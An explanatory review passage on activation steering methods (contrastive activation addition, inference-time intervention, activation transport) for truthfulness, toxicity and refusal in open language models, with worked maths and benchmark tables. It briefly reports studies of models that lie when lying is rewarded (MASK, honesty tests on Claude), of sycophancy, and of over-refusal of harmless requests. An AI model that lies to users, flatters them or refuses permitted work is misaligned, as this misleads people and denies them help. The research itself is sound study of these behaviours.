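# Steering vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and refusal in language models: what carries over from one concept to another

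## Steering vectors, the three concepts and three senses of transfer

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal computation while the model generates text. The aim is to strengthen or weaken some property of the output, for example to get fewer false answers or fewer insults, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. One of the best-known early papers, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), introduced a method of the same name (ITI) to make models answer more truthfully.

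Researchers have since applied the same idea to toxic language and to refusal, a model's habit of declining certain requests. A method that works for truthfulness could carry over to these concepts in at least three senses, and the experimental results differ for each. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models with published weights, most of them between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The numbers may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

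### From text to activations

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a long vector of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

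A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, parallel units that move information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 of them in every layer, and each computes its own vector of 128 numbers before its output goes back into the residual stream. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

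An activation is any of the vectors that appear along the way: the residual stream after layer 13, for instance, or the output of a single head. Steering changes one of them mid-computation:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, which can be negative.

Adding αv to an activation x can have a sensible effect because later parts of the network read the activation through weighted sums. If one such sum was w·x before the change, it is w·x + α(w·v) afterwards. The added term is proportional to α and is zero for units whose weights are at right angles to v. (Real models also rescale the activation before each reading, which complicates the arithmetic a little.) So if the model encodes a concept as a direction, moving along that direction should strengthen or weaken the concept for everything downstream. The added term does not depend on x, so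 one vector serves for every prompt, which is convenient for some concepts but a problem for refusal.

### Making the vector

The standard way to find v is the difference in means. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it, run them all through the model, and subtract the average activation of the second group from the average of the first. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this into a procedure that many later papers copy. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses matched pairs: the same question twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. For N pairs,

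v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a(…) is the activation at a chosen layer. Four made-up activations with two numbers each are enough to see what the pairing buys.

| | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Question 2 | (4, 7) | (2, 5) | (2, 2) |
| Average | (3.5, 4) | (1.5, 3) | (2, 1) |

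The steering vector is (2, 1). The two questions differ a lot in the second number, perhaps because one is about medicine and the other about law, but that difference appears in both the positive and negative examples, so subtracting mostly cancels it. Subtracting the negative example for question 1 from the positive example for question 2 would instead give (3, 6), a vector that mainly reflects the topic.

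A new activation, (0, 4), becomes (2, 5) with α = 1, (4, 6) with α = 2, and (−2, 3) with α = −1. At α = 2 the added vector is longer than the original activation (about 4.5 against 4). The ratio of these lengths, the relative strength, is a better guide than α alone to how strongly the model has been perturbed.

In the real procedure, the pairs are multiple-choice questions with two options. One question in the set for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) is whether the model consents to speaking with more slang, as its developers want. Panickssery and colleagues append "A" or "B" to each question, record the residual stream at that letter, and average the differences over hundreds of pairs. This takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also randomise which letter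 stands for the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might encode little more than the letter A.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues try every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 on 50 held-out questions and keep the one with the largest effect, which for Llama 2 7B Chat is layer 13 or a neighbour. When they project the refusal activations onto two dimensions, the refusing and complying answers separate at layer 10 but not at layer 9, which gives some reason to expect a threshold around there. They then test a range of strengths at the chosen layer.

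At generation time they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Tan and colleagues describe adding it at the last token position, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding it at every token position. All three call the method CAA, but the same α can add a different total amount of the vector in each, so strengths from different papers are hard to compare even for the same concept.

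### Turning three concepts into scores

Truthfulness has the most developed test. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" therefore passes, and a model that said it 817 times would be perfectly truthful. To close that loophole the benchmark also scores informativeness, and Li and colleagues use the product of the two, true × informative, as their main measure. The correction matters a great deal: the best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. (A human participant managed 94% and 87%.)

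Grading free text is slow, so many steering papers use the multiple-choice scores. On MC1, the model gets a point if it assigns a higher probability to the one correct answer than to any of the four or five incorrect ones. MC2 allows several correct answers and measures their share of the total probability. Suppose two true answers get 0.03 and 0.02, and two false ones get 0.04 and 0.01. MC2 is then 0.05/0.10, or 50%, but the model scores nothing on MC1 because a false answer has the highest probability. The two scores are not interchangeable. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) reports 21% on MC1 and 33% on MC2 for the same unsteered model, Google's Gemma2-2B. The MC1 score is barely better than guessing among five or six options.

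Many people now run MC1 by showing the model all the options at once and asking it to choose. Several wrong answers may be paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The TruthfulQA team raised this problem in a later post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, and released a version with two options per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, so the team thinks the old results are probably sound, but still recommends the new version.

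Toxicity tests work differently, because there is no right answer to compare with. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and had models continue from the first half. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning so rude or unreasonable that others would probably quit the conversation. They counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. *ToxiGen* (2022) contains more than 274,000 machine-written sentences that mention 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. Most of the toxicity is implicit, so a filter for swearwords won't catch it.

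A toxicity score depends on the classifier as well as the text. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on human text but 80% on text from GPT-2. They also cite evidence that such tools overrate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority identity or is in African American English. Rodríguez and colleagues scored Gemma2-2B's continuations twice, and a dedicated classifier rated 4.2% of them toxic while a general language model rated 13.4% toxic. Comparing toxicity rates between papers therefore requires checking which judge each paper used. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. After that date, nobody will be able to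 score new steering experiments with the tool used for the older results.

A fair test of refusal counts refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model should decline a request for help with a break-in but not a question about how locks work. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal. Suppose a vector raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 99% and refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 40%. The vector looks excellent if we count only the harmful requests, but few people would want to use the model. The refusal score in the CAA experiments is the average probability that the model gives to the refusing option in a multiple-choice question. This is a good way to see whether the vector has an effect, but it can't show whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

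Truthfulness concerns the content of an answer. Toxicity concerns the manner of the text, which can be toxic whether or not it is true. Refusal is a decision that should depend on the request. Adding the same vector on every prompt therefore suits refusal worst, and it suits toxicity best, since hardly any prompt calls for more toxic text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) similarly criticises CAA for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present in a given context, so that the same α can produce quite different levels of the behaviour. One response is conditional steering, in which the intervention depends on the input.

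The scores are also not independent of each other. Because TruthfulQA counts a non-answer as true, a vector that only made the model refuse more often would raise its truthfulness score, unless the score also measured informativeness. A model that has broken down into bland repetition will score as non-toxic.

### Measuring the damage

That last case is why steering papers report what happens to the rest of the model. Li and colleagues use two measures that need no questions, only ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It goes up when the model gets worse at predicting text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the steered model with its unsteered self:

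KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

summed over possible next tokens t, with P the steered probabilities and Q the original ones. If the original model put 0.8 and 0.2 on two candidate tokens and the steered one puts 0.5 on each, the KL divergence is about 0.22; with no change it is zero. KL divergence registers every change, including harmless ones, whereas cross-entropy registers only changes that make prediction better or worse.

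Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 14, roughly what Gemma2-2B has on Wikipedia sentences, means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues' tables report two kinds of perplexity, and steering can worsen one without affecting the other. The first is the steered model's perplexity on human text, which tests whether it still predicts language well. The second is a separate model's perplexity on the steered model's output, which tests whether that output looks fluent.

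The remaining measures are exams. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, from science to the humanities. GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems, where the model has to write out several steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Format matters here too. Rodríguez and colleagues report ordinary MMLU accuracy, with five solved examples in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues cut each question down to two options and report the average probability of the correct one. Their unsteered model scores 0.63, and a model with no preference between the options would score 0.5, so a drop of a few hundredths is a fair part of that 0.13 margin. Raj's GSM8K test has 64 questions, so each one is worth about 1.6 percentage points.

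A drop in score on any of these benchmarks is called capability loss. Each benchmark tests only a small part of what a model can do, so a model's MMLU score may not drop even if it gets worse at arithmetic.

### What "transfer" can mean

The weakest claim is method transfer, which means that the same steps work for a new concept once somebody supplies new examples. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* uses the CAA method with pairs of refusing and complying answers. It subtracts one set of activations from the other at the last token and applies the result to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The method did not have to change, but the experiment still included a new search through every layer of every model.

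Settings transfer means that the layer, heads and strength chosen for one concept also suit another, which would make such searches unnecessary. There is decent evidence that the layer transfers. Tan and colleagues found the best layer "remarkably consistent" across their 40 datasets, and used layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of them. The datasets share a multiple-choice format, which may explain some of the consistency. Strength seems to transfer less well. When Rodríguez and colleagues tuned ITI on Gemma2-2B, the best setting was a strength of 8 on the attention outputs for toxicity and a strength of 2 on the MLP outputs for truthfulness. However, they chose the first under a limit on perplexity and the second under a condition on MMLU, so the change of concept may not explain the whole difference.

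Vector transfer, the strongest claim, means that a vector made for one concept changes behaviour on another without any new examples. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and subtracted it while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. The model's score rose slightly.

Answering "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments, ITI works on both toxicity and truthfulness, but its best settings differ between the two. Tan and colleagues were able to use the same layer for 40 datasets, but they computed a new vector for each, and two vectors at the same layer can point in unrelated directions. The sycophancy result does not mean that a sycophancy vector could replace one built from true and false answers, or that the two would work best at the same strength.

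Vector transfer is also the kind of transfer that people often hope not to find. Someone who wants only to make text less toxic would prefer that the toxicity vector not affect truthfulness or refusal. When it does, the effect is usually called entanglement.

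## The method built for truthfulness

Li and colleagues compared how often LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's first open models, answered TruthfulQA questions correctly with how often a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones by reading the model's activations. The classifier scored about 40 percentage points higher, which suggested that the network contained information about truth that didn't reach its output. They developed inference-time intervention (ITI) to try to close that gap by shifting the activations of a few attention heads while the model generates text. LLaMA-7B is long obsolete, but researchers still use ITI as a baseline for truthfulness steering, and most of the procedure can be applied to any concept for which someone can label examples.

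### From questions to a shift

TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues join each answer to its question, which turns the 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled 1 for true or 0 for false. They run every pair through LLaMA-7B and record what each attention head outputs at the last token. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, the same layout as Llama 2 7B Chat, so each pair yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

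They then train a probe for every head. A probe is a linear classifier, and this one tries to guess the label from a single head's vector:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output, θ is a list of 128 learned weights, and the sigmoid function converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Four fifths of the pairs go into training and the rest into validation. Many heads give an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best, the 18th head of layer 14, gives 83.3% on the validation pairs.

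Li and colleagues then ranked all 1,024 heads by validation accuracy and modified only the top K. They settled on K = 48, less than 5% of the heads.

The paper compares three candidate directions for each selected head. The probe weight direction is the vector θ that the probe learned, which is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates true from false answers. The mean shift is the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier technique by Collin Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction that separates the two answers in a pair without using labels for which one is true. Labels are used only afterwards, to decide which way to push along that direction.

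The probe weight and the mean shift can differ a lot when the activations form stretched clouds instead of round ones. The best boundary then tilts, and the probe weight, which is perpendicular to it, no longer points from one average to the other.

During generation, ITI changes how a layer's heads write to the residual stream:

x_new = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

The sum runs over the heads h in the layer. The vector x is the residual stream before the heads add to it, a_h is the normal output of head h, and Q_h is the matrix that maps the head's 128 numbers to the residual stream's 4,096. Here θ_h is whichever direction the researcher chose, scaled to length 1, or zero if the head is not in the top K. The standard deviation of the head's activations along θ_h is σ_h. The strength α is the same for all heads and sets how many standard deviations to move along θ_h. In CAA, α multiplies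 the raw difference in means, so α values from the two methods are not comparable.

Suppose a head has two numbers instead of 128, and its average activation is (0.58, 0.44) on true answers and (0.40, 0.20) on false ones. The difference is (0.18, 0.24), which has length 0.3, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the added vector is 15 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and an activation of (0.5, 0.1) becomes (2.3, 2.5). The added vector has length 3, ten times the distance between the two averages, and it moves the activation far outside the head's normal range.

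Even large pushes mostly leave the model intact. When Li and colleagues pushed heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, LLaMA-7B barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the original. Their explanation is that no single head can do much damage to fluency or knowledge, but pushing many heads in a coordinated way can still change a broad tendency such as telling the truth.

The model repeats the same addition for every token it generates. The added term does not depend on the prompt, so it is constant for each layer, and one can write it into the model's weights once. Li and colleagues published a Llama 2 model edited this way.

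### A score with an easy way out

The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain of the answer, and a worked example that gives this reply to a question about the square root of banana. The evasive reply, which counts as true, is therefore already in the context before the test question. A steering method could get a high truthfulness score just by making those four words more likely. Multiplying truthfulness by informativeness removes most of that advantage. For example, a model that is 90% truthful but informative only half of the time scores 45%.

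The published answers that count as flips from false to true include both real corrections and dodges. The unsteered model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror is seven years of bad luck, and the steered model's answer is that the pieces will break. For the question of which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, steering changes the answer from chocolate to "I have no comment." For a question about which cities get more rainfall than Seattle, the steered answer only gives the amount of rain Seattle gets.

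Raising α makes the model more truthful, but it also produces more "no comment" replies, so the product of truthfulness and informativeness rises at first and then falls. Li and colleagues varied both K and α, using 81 questions in total, and chose K = 48 and α = 15 as a compromise between several scores. They have no theory that predicts these values, and they advise users to choose α by trial and error, setting it higher if they are very worried about false answers and lower if they also need the model to be helpful.

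Later work suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports the same product for a method that borrows from control theory. On Llama-3-8B, the method raised this product by about 17% while more than 96% of the answers stayed informative.

### The 2023 results

The original results come from two experimental designs. For plain LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, so that ITI had no more data than would fit into a prompt. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on LLaMA, they used half of the questions to find directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves.

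| Model and method | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| + fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 0.01 |
| + ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 0.40 |
| + few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – |
| + few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | – |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Alpaca + ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 0.61 |
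| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Vicuna + ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 1.41 |

The best-known result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this truthfulness, but it is the truthfulness score multiplied by the informativeness score. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Both measures roughly doubled and stayed close together, so very little of the gain came from evasive answers. Vicuna, however, became less informative. Its truthfulness reached 88.6%, but the product was only 74.0%, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to about 84%.

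Few-shot prompting, which puts solved TruthfulQA examples before the question, beat ITI on LLaMA-7B and needs no access to activations. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting gained another 1.9 points. Fine-tuning made the model nearly as truthful as ITI did, but with fewer informative answers. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's free-text score by 13 points but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the improvement.

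Li and colleagues compared directions on LLaMA-7B, using the two-halves design and the best α for each candidate. The mean shift scored 42.3% on true × informative, the probe weight direction 34.8%, CCS 33.4% and random directions 31.2%, against 30.5% without steering. So the direction that best detects truth is not the best one to steer along. Choosing heads also mattered, since steering all of them gave a best score of only 35.4%.

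They also applied the intervention, with the same directions, K and α, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. On both, the model only had to rank the right answer above one plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. MMLU accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. These gains are modest, but they are evidence that the vector contains something more general than the quirks of TruthfulQA.

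It is an open question how well a truthfulness direction generalises across domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes directions that track truth in one domain from a direction that tracks it in all of them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with most of the domain-specific directions improved truthfulness, while steering with the general one reduced it. Steering also had minimal effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. On this evidence, steering mainly makes a model more confident in correct answers it already favours, and there is less reason to expect it to correct wrong ones.

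### Later tests of the same method

OpenAI has retired the two fine-tuned GPT-3 models that graded the answers for the original scores, so *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used a replacement judge. With the new judge, the mean-shift version of ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 23.1% to 29.9%, a gain of 6.8 points, compared with the 11.8 points Li and colleagues had found. Automatic judges may also overrate steered models. When LLaMA-7B was steered with the paper's own method, the judge rated 58.0% of answers true and a panel of ten people rated 47.9% true, while the two nearly agreed on the unsteered model (24.0% and 23.4%). The paper also reports that larger models answer "I have no comment" more often, so steering scales poorly beyond 7 billion parameters unless it is combined with few-shot prompting.

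Modern chat models also start from a much higher baseline than Alpaca did. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on 100 TruthfulQA questions. The unsteered model gave 59 answers that were both true and informative, and the best ITI setting gave 56. That difference is well within the noise, so the test found no benefit from ITI but doesn't show that it does harm. The test also stopped at α = 5, which might be too weak. Asking the model to reason step by step gained 12 points in a separate run with 200 questions. Sun's explanation is that chat training has already produced most of the gains that steering could offer.

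The gain from ITI seems to depend on the model in a way that its starting score doesn't predict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, ran ITI on six chat models, and it helped four of them. Gemma2 9B rose from 58.5% to 77.0% on true × informative, and Mistral 7B rose from 77.7% to 81.0% despite having the highest starting score of the six. Llama 3 8B stayed flat. Llama 2 7B had plenty of room to improve at 56.7%, but it fell to 50.9% because more of its answers became uninformative, although that drop is no bigger than the variation between test splits.

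*Adaptive Activation Steering* and *IDEEA* both attribute part of the problem to using a single fixed direction, and both use several instead. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, varying the strength with the probe's output raised LLaMA-7B's score from 27.6% to 29.7%, while using several directions at constant strength raised it to 40.4%. *IDEEA* chooses a direction for each input, and its better variant averaged a 34% relative gain over the unsteered models, compared with 16% for ITI.

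### From truthfulness to honesty

Much of the newer work aims at honesty instead of truthfulness. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even when the belief is wrong. The MASK benchmark tests honesty by asking a model a question neutrally, asking again in a situation that rewards lying, and comparing the two answers.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, changed where the push happens. Most methods that steer the residual stream act at one layer. Góral and colleagues compute a direction for every layer, from the differences between activations on honest and dishonest prompts, and spread the strength over the layers in a bell curve:

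α_l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2w²)

Here l is the layer, μ is the centre of the curve and w is its width. In a hypothetical example with 32 layers, μ = 16 and w = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14.

They tested seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Honesty on MASK rose from 20.8% to 38.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas steering the Qwen model at a single layer lowered its score to 24.4%. To check whether the shape of the curve mattered as well as the total strength, they applied the same total strength in a flat spread, a random spread and a block of neighbouring layers. The bell curve did best on both models used in this comparison. On Mistral-7B, however, steering at one layer reached 40.7% and the bell curve 32.9%. According to the abstract, the bell curve beat both baselines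 in six of the seven models, but according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering in five.

These numbers warrant caution because Góral and colleagues tuned every method on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including the tuning questions. It is also odd that, on two Qwen models, a search over layers and strengths returned single-layer settings that did worse than no steering. Presumably those settings did best on the tuning questions partly by luck, and part of the bell curve's advantage may be that it is harder to get badly wrong.

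*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* (2026) steers at one layer but changes only some of the tokens. It uses a classifier trained on honest and dishonest replies to set a boundary, and leaves tokens already on the honest side unchanged. One version moves the remaining tokens to a fixed point on the honest side. Another reflects them across the boundary, so tokens close to it hardly move.

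On Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than most models in this literature, the fixed-point version raised MASK honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror version raised it to 75.5%. But when a judge compared steered and unsteered replies to ordinary requests, it preferred the steered reply only about 9% of the time with the fixed-point version and about 42% with the mirror version. A rate of 50% would mean no loss. Activations from ordinary prompts happened to lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the fixed-point version gave them a large, unnecessary push.

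Honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning in tests at Anthropic. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make Claude models more honest in five settings where they lie. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and well-chosen prompts brought it to 65%. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* attributes such steering failures largely to poor example data and a badly chosen layer. That may be right, but its results come from different models, so they can't confirm the explanation for Claude.

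### Which steps depend on truth

Most of ITI depends on truthfulness only through the labels. Training the probes, ranking the heads, computing the averages and standard deviations, and adding the shift would all run unchanged if a label of 1 meant "polite" or "refuses." The procedure does assume a complete piece of text whose last token reflects the label. For toxicity, a labelled sentence is enough. For refusal, one first has to decide whether the label describes the request or the reply, because a vector built from harmful and harmless requests may differ from one built from refusing and complying replies.

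K and α are harder to carry over, since Li and colleagues picked them using truthfulness scores. Measuring the shift in standard deviations makes heads with large and small activations comparable, but it doesn't show how many standard deviations a concept needs. The upper limit on α also came largely from the point where "no comment" replies start to offset the gain, and a toxicity score has no such point. Even for truthfulness, the values don't seem stable. Li and colleagues used α between 15 and 20, *IDEEA* searched only 2, 4 and 6, and the best of Sun's three settings was 1. Differences in implementation may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that copying the numbers to a new concept may not work.

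The 48 heads were also chosen for truthfulness, though the choice may not be specific to TruthfulQA. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) selects its heads using 292 examples from HaluEval, a set of questions with faithful and made-up answers. On TruthfulQA, its method matched ITI on truthfulness and produced more informative answers. Head choices can therefore carry over from one kind of truthfulness to another, but this is little evidence that heads chosen for truthfulness would help reduce insults. The preference for the mean shift over the probe weight direction also rests on truthfulness data alone.

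This leads to some testable predictions. With toxicity labels, some heads should separate toxic from harmless text well above chance, and shifting them along the directions found should work clearly better than shifting them in a random direction. Reusing K = 48 and α = 15 should work less well than searching for new values. Refusal should be harder, since a vector strong enough to increase refusals of harmful requests should also increase refusals of harmless ones.

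## Repeating the method for toxicity

To use ITI against toxicity, one replaces the true and false answers with non-toxic and toxic sentences, fits new directions, and searches again for which heads or layers to shift and how strongly. Sentences labelled for toxicity are easy to get from ToxiGen and from the large set of comments that Jigsaw released.

For sentences, more than for short answers, researchers must choose which token's activation to read. ITI uses the last token, but the offensive word in an insult may come much earlier. Rodríguez and colleagues compared two options on Gemma2-2B with one of their own methods. Reading the last token reduced toxic continuations to 0.47% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 48.5%. Averaging over all tokens reduced toxic continuations to 0.70% and lowered MMLU accuracy only to 51.9%, so they chose averaging.

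The same study compares the two concepts most directly, because it tests five steering methods on both toxicity and TruthfulQA with the same two models.

### Five methods as straight lines

Most steering methods change each number in an activation (a unit) separately, replacing its original value a with ωa + β, where ω rescales the value and β shifts it. The five methods differ in how they choose ω and β, and in what the steering strength λ (called α in the earlier formulas) multiplies.

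| Method | New value | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | a + λβ | β is the difference between the activations on one positive and one negative prompt |
| AurA | ωa | ω is smaller the better the unit separates toxic from non-toxic text |
| ITI | a + λβ | β comes from the weights of a probe |
| Mean-AcT | a + λβ | β is the difference in means |
| Linear-AcT | (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β) | ω and β together match the mean and the spread |

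AurA, which Xavier Suau and colleagues designed for toxicity, is the only one of the five methods that doesn't shift activations. It computes each unit's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It then multiplies the unit's output by 2 − 2 × AUROC, so there is no strength to tune. An AUROC of 0.5 means the unit's values don't distinguish toxic sentences from non-toxic ones, and its output is unchanged. At 0.75 the output is halved, and at 1 it becomes zero.

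Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT are the team's own methods. AcT stands for Activation Transport, after optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. For a single unit, this means sorting the values from toxic text and the values from non-toxic text, then mapping each toxic value to the non-toxic value of the same rank. Linear-AcT fits a straight line to those pairs.

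Suppose a unit takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 on three non-toxic ones. The best line is 0.5a − 1, which maps 2, 4 and 6 to 0, 1 and 2. A difference in means would subtract 3 from each toxic value, giving −1, 1 and 3. The average is right, but −1 and 3 are outside the non-toxic range of 0 to 2.

With Linear-AcT, there is therefore no reason to raise λ above 1, since that setting already moves the toxic values to where the non-toxic ones are. ITI's λ has no equivalent setting, so one has to search for a good value each time.

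Mean-AcT uses the same formula as CAA, but it changes many layers at once, averages over tokens, and fits the layers in order, steering the first before it fits the second. Fitting in order seems to help only a little. On Gemma2-2B it lowered Mean-AcT's toxicity from 0.62% to 0.54%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The ITI in this comparison isn't quite the original either. It uses the probe weight direction, which did worse than the mean shift in the original truthfulness tests. Rodríguez and colleagues also tried ITI on MLP outputs and normalisation layers (which rescale activations), which have no attention heads to rank.

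### The same methods on both tasks

For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted how many continuations a classifier flagged as toxic. For truthfulness, they used the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA. Each row below shows the method's result at the site and strength that worked best for the task.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU change, toxicity | MC1 (%) | MMLU change, truthfulness |
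|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17 | – | 21.05 | – |
| + ActAdd | 3.96 | −0.1 | 23.01 | −0.3 |
| + AurA | 2.12 | −0.1 | 21.20 | −0.4 |
| + ITI | 0.74 | −0.5 | 24.53 | −1.7 |
| + Mean-AcT | 0.54 | −1.5 | 25.07 | −1.3 |
| + Linear-AcT | 0.56 | −1.8 | 26.00 | −1.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80 | – | 25.46 | – |
| + ActAdd | 5.57 | +0.2 | 26.19 | +0.1 |
| + AurA | 1.90 | +0.2 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| + ITI | 1.60 | −0.6 | 30.11 | −0.6 |
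| + Mean-AcT | 1.38 | −0.7 | 32.88 | −0.5 |
| + Linear-AcT | 1.35 | −0.8 | 33.22 | −0.6 |

ITI and the two AcT methods work for both truthfulness and toxicity. ITI cut toxicity by a factor of 5.6 on Gemma2-2B and 3.6 on Llama3-8B, and it raised MC1 by 3.48 and 4.65 points, respectively.

AurA cut toxicity by a factor of two to three with almost no loss in MMLU accuracy, but it hardly changed truthfulness, perhaps because it can only turn units down. Insults may depend on units that respond to insults, in which case weakening those units is enough, but there may be no comparable set of units that can be weakened to make a model more accurate. ActAdd had little effect on toxicity in either model and raised MC1 by two points on Gemma2-2B. It builds its vector from a single pair of prompts, which may be too few to cover the many ways a sentence can be toxic.

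The reduction factors for toxicity are imprecise because they rest on small counts. Without steering, Gemma2-2B produced about 42 toxic texts in 1,000 continuations (4.17%). ITI reduced that to about 7, and the AcT methods to 5 or 6. A difference of one or two texts can't establish which method is best. The size of the reduction also depends on the judge. When a language model graded the same continuations, ITI's improvement fell from a factor of 5.6 to 2.5 on Gemma2-2B, and from 3.6 to 2.3 on Llama3-8B.

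The settings carried over much less well than the method. For toxicity, ITI worked best on the attention outputs, at a strength of 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B. For truthfulness, it worked best on the MLP outputs, at a strength of 2 on both models. The breakdown by site for Gemma2-2B shows the effect of using one task's best site for the other.

| Where ITI acts | Best strength, toxicity | Toxic continuations (%) | Best strength, truthfulness | MC1 (%) |
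|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 4.17 | – | 21.05 |
| Attention outputs | 8 | 0.74 | 5 | 23.18 |
| Normalisation after attention and MLP | 13 | 3.08 | 8 | 23.16 |
| MLP outputs | 1 | 4.50 | 2 | 24.53 |

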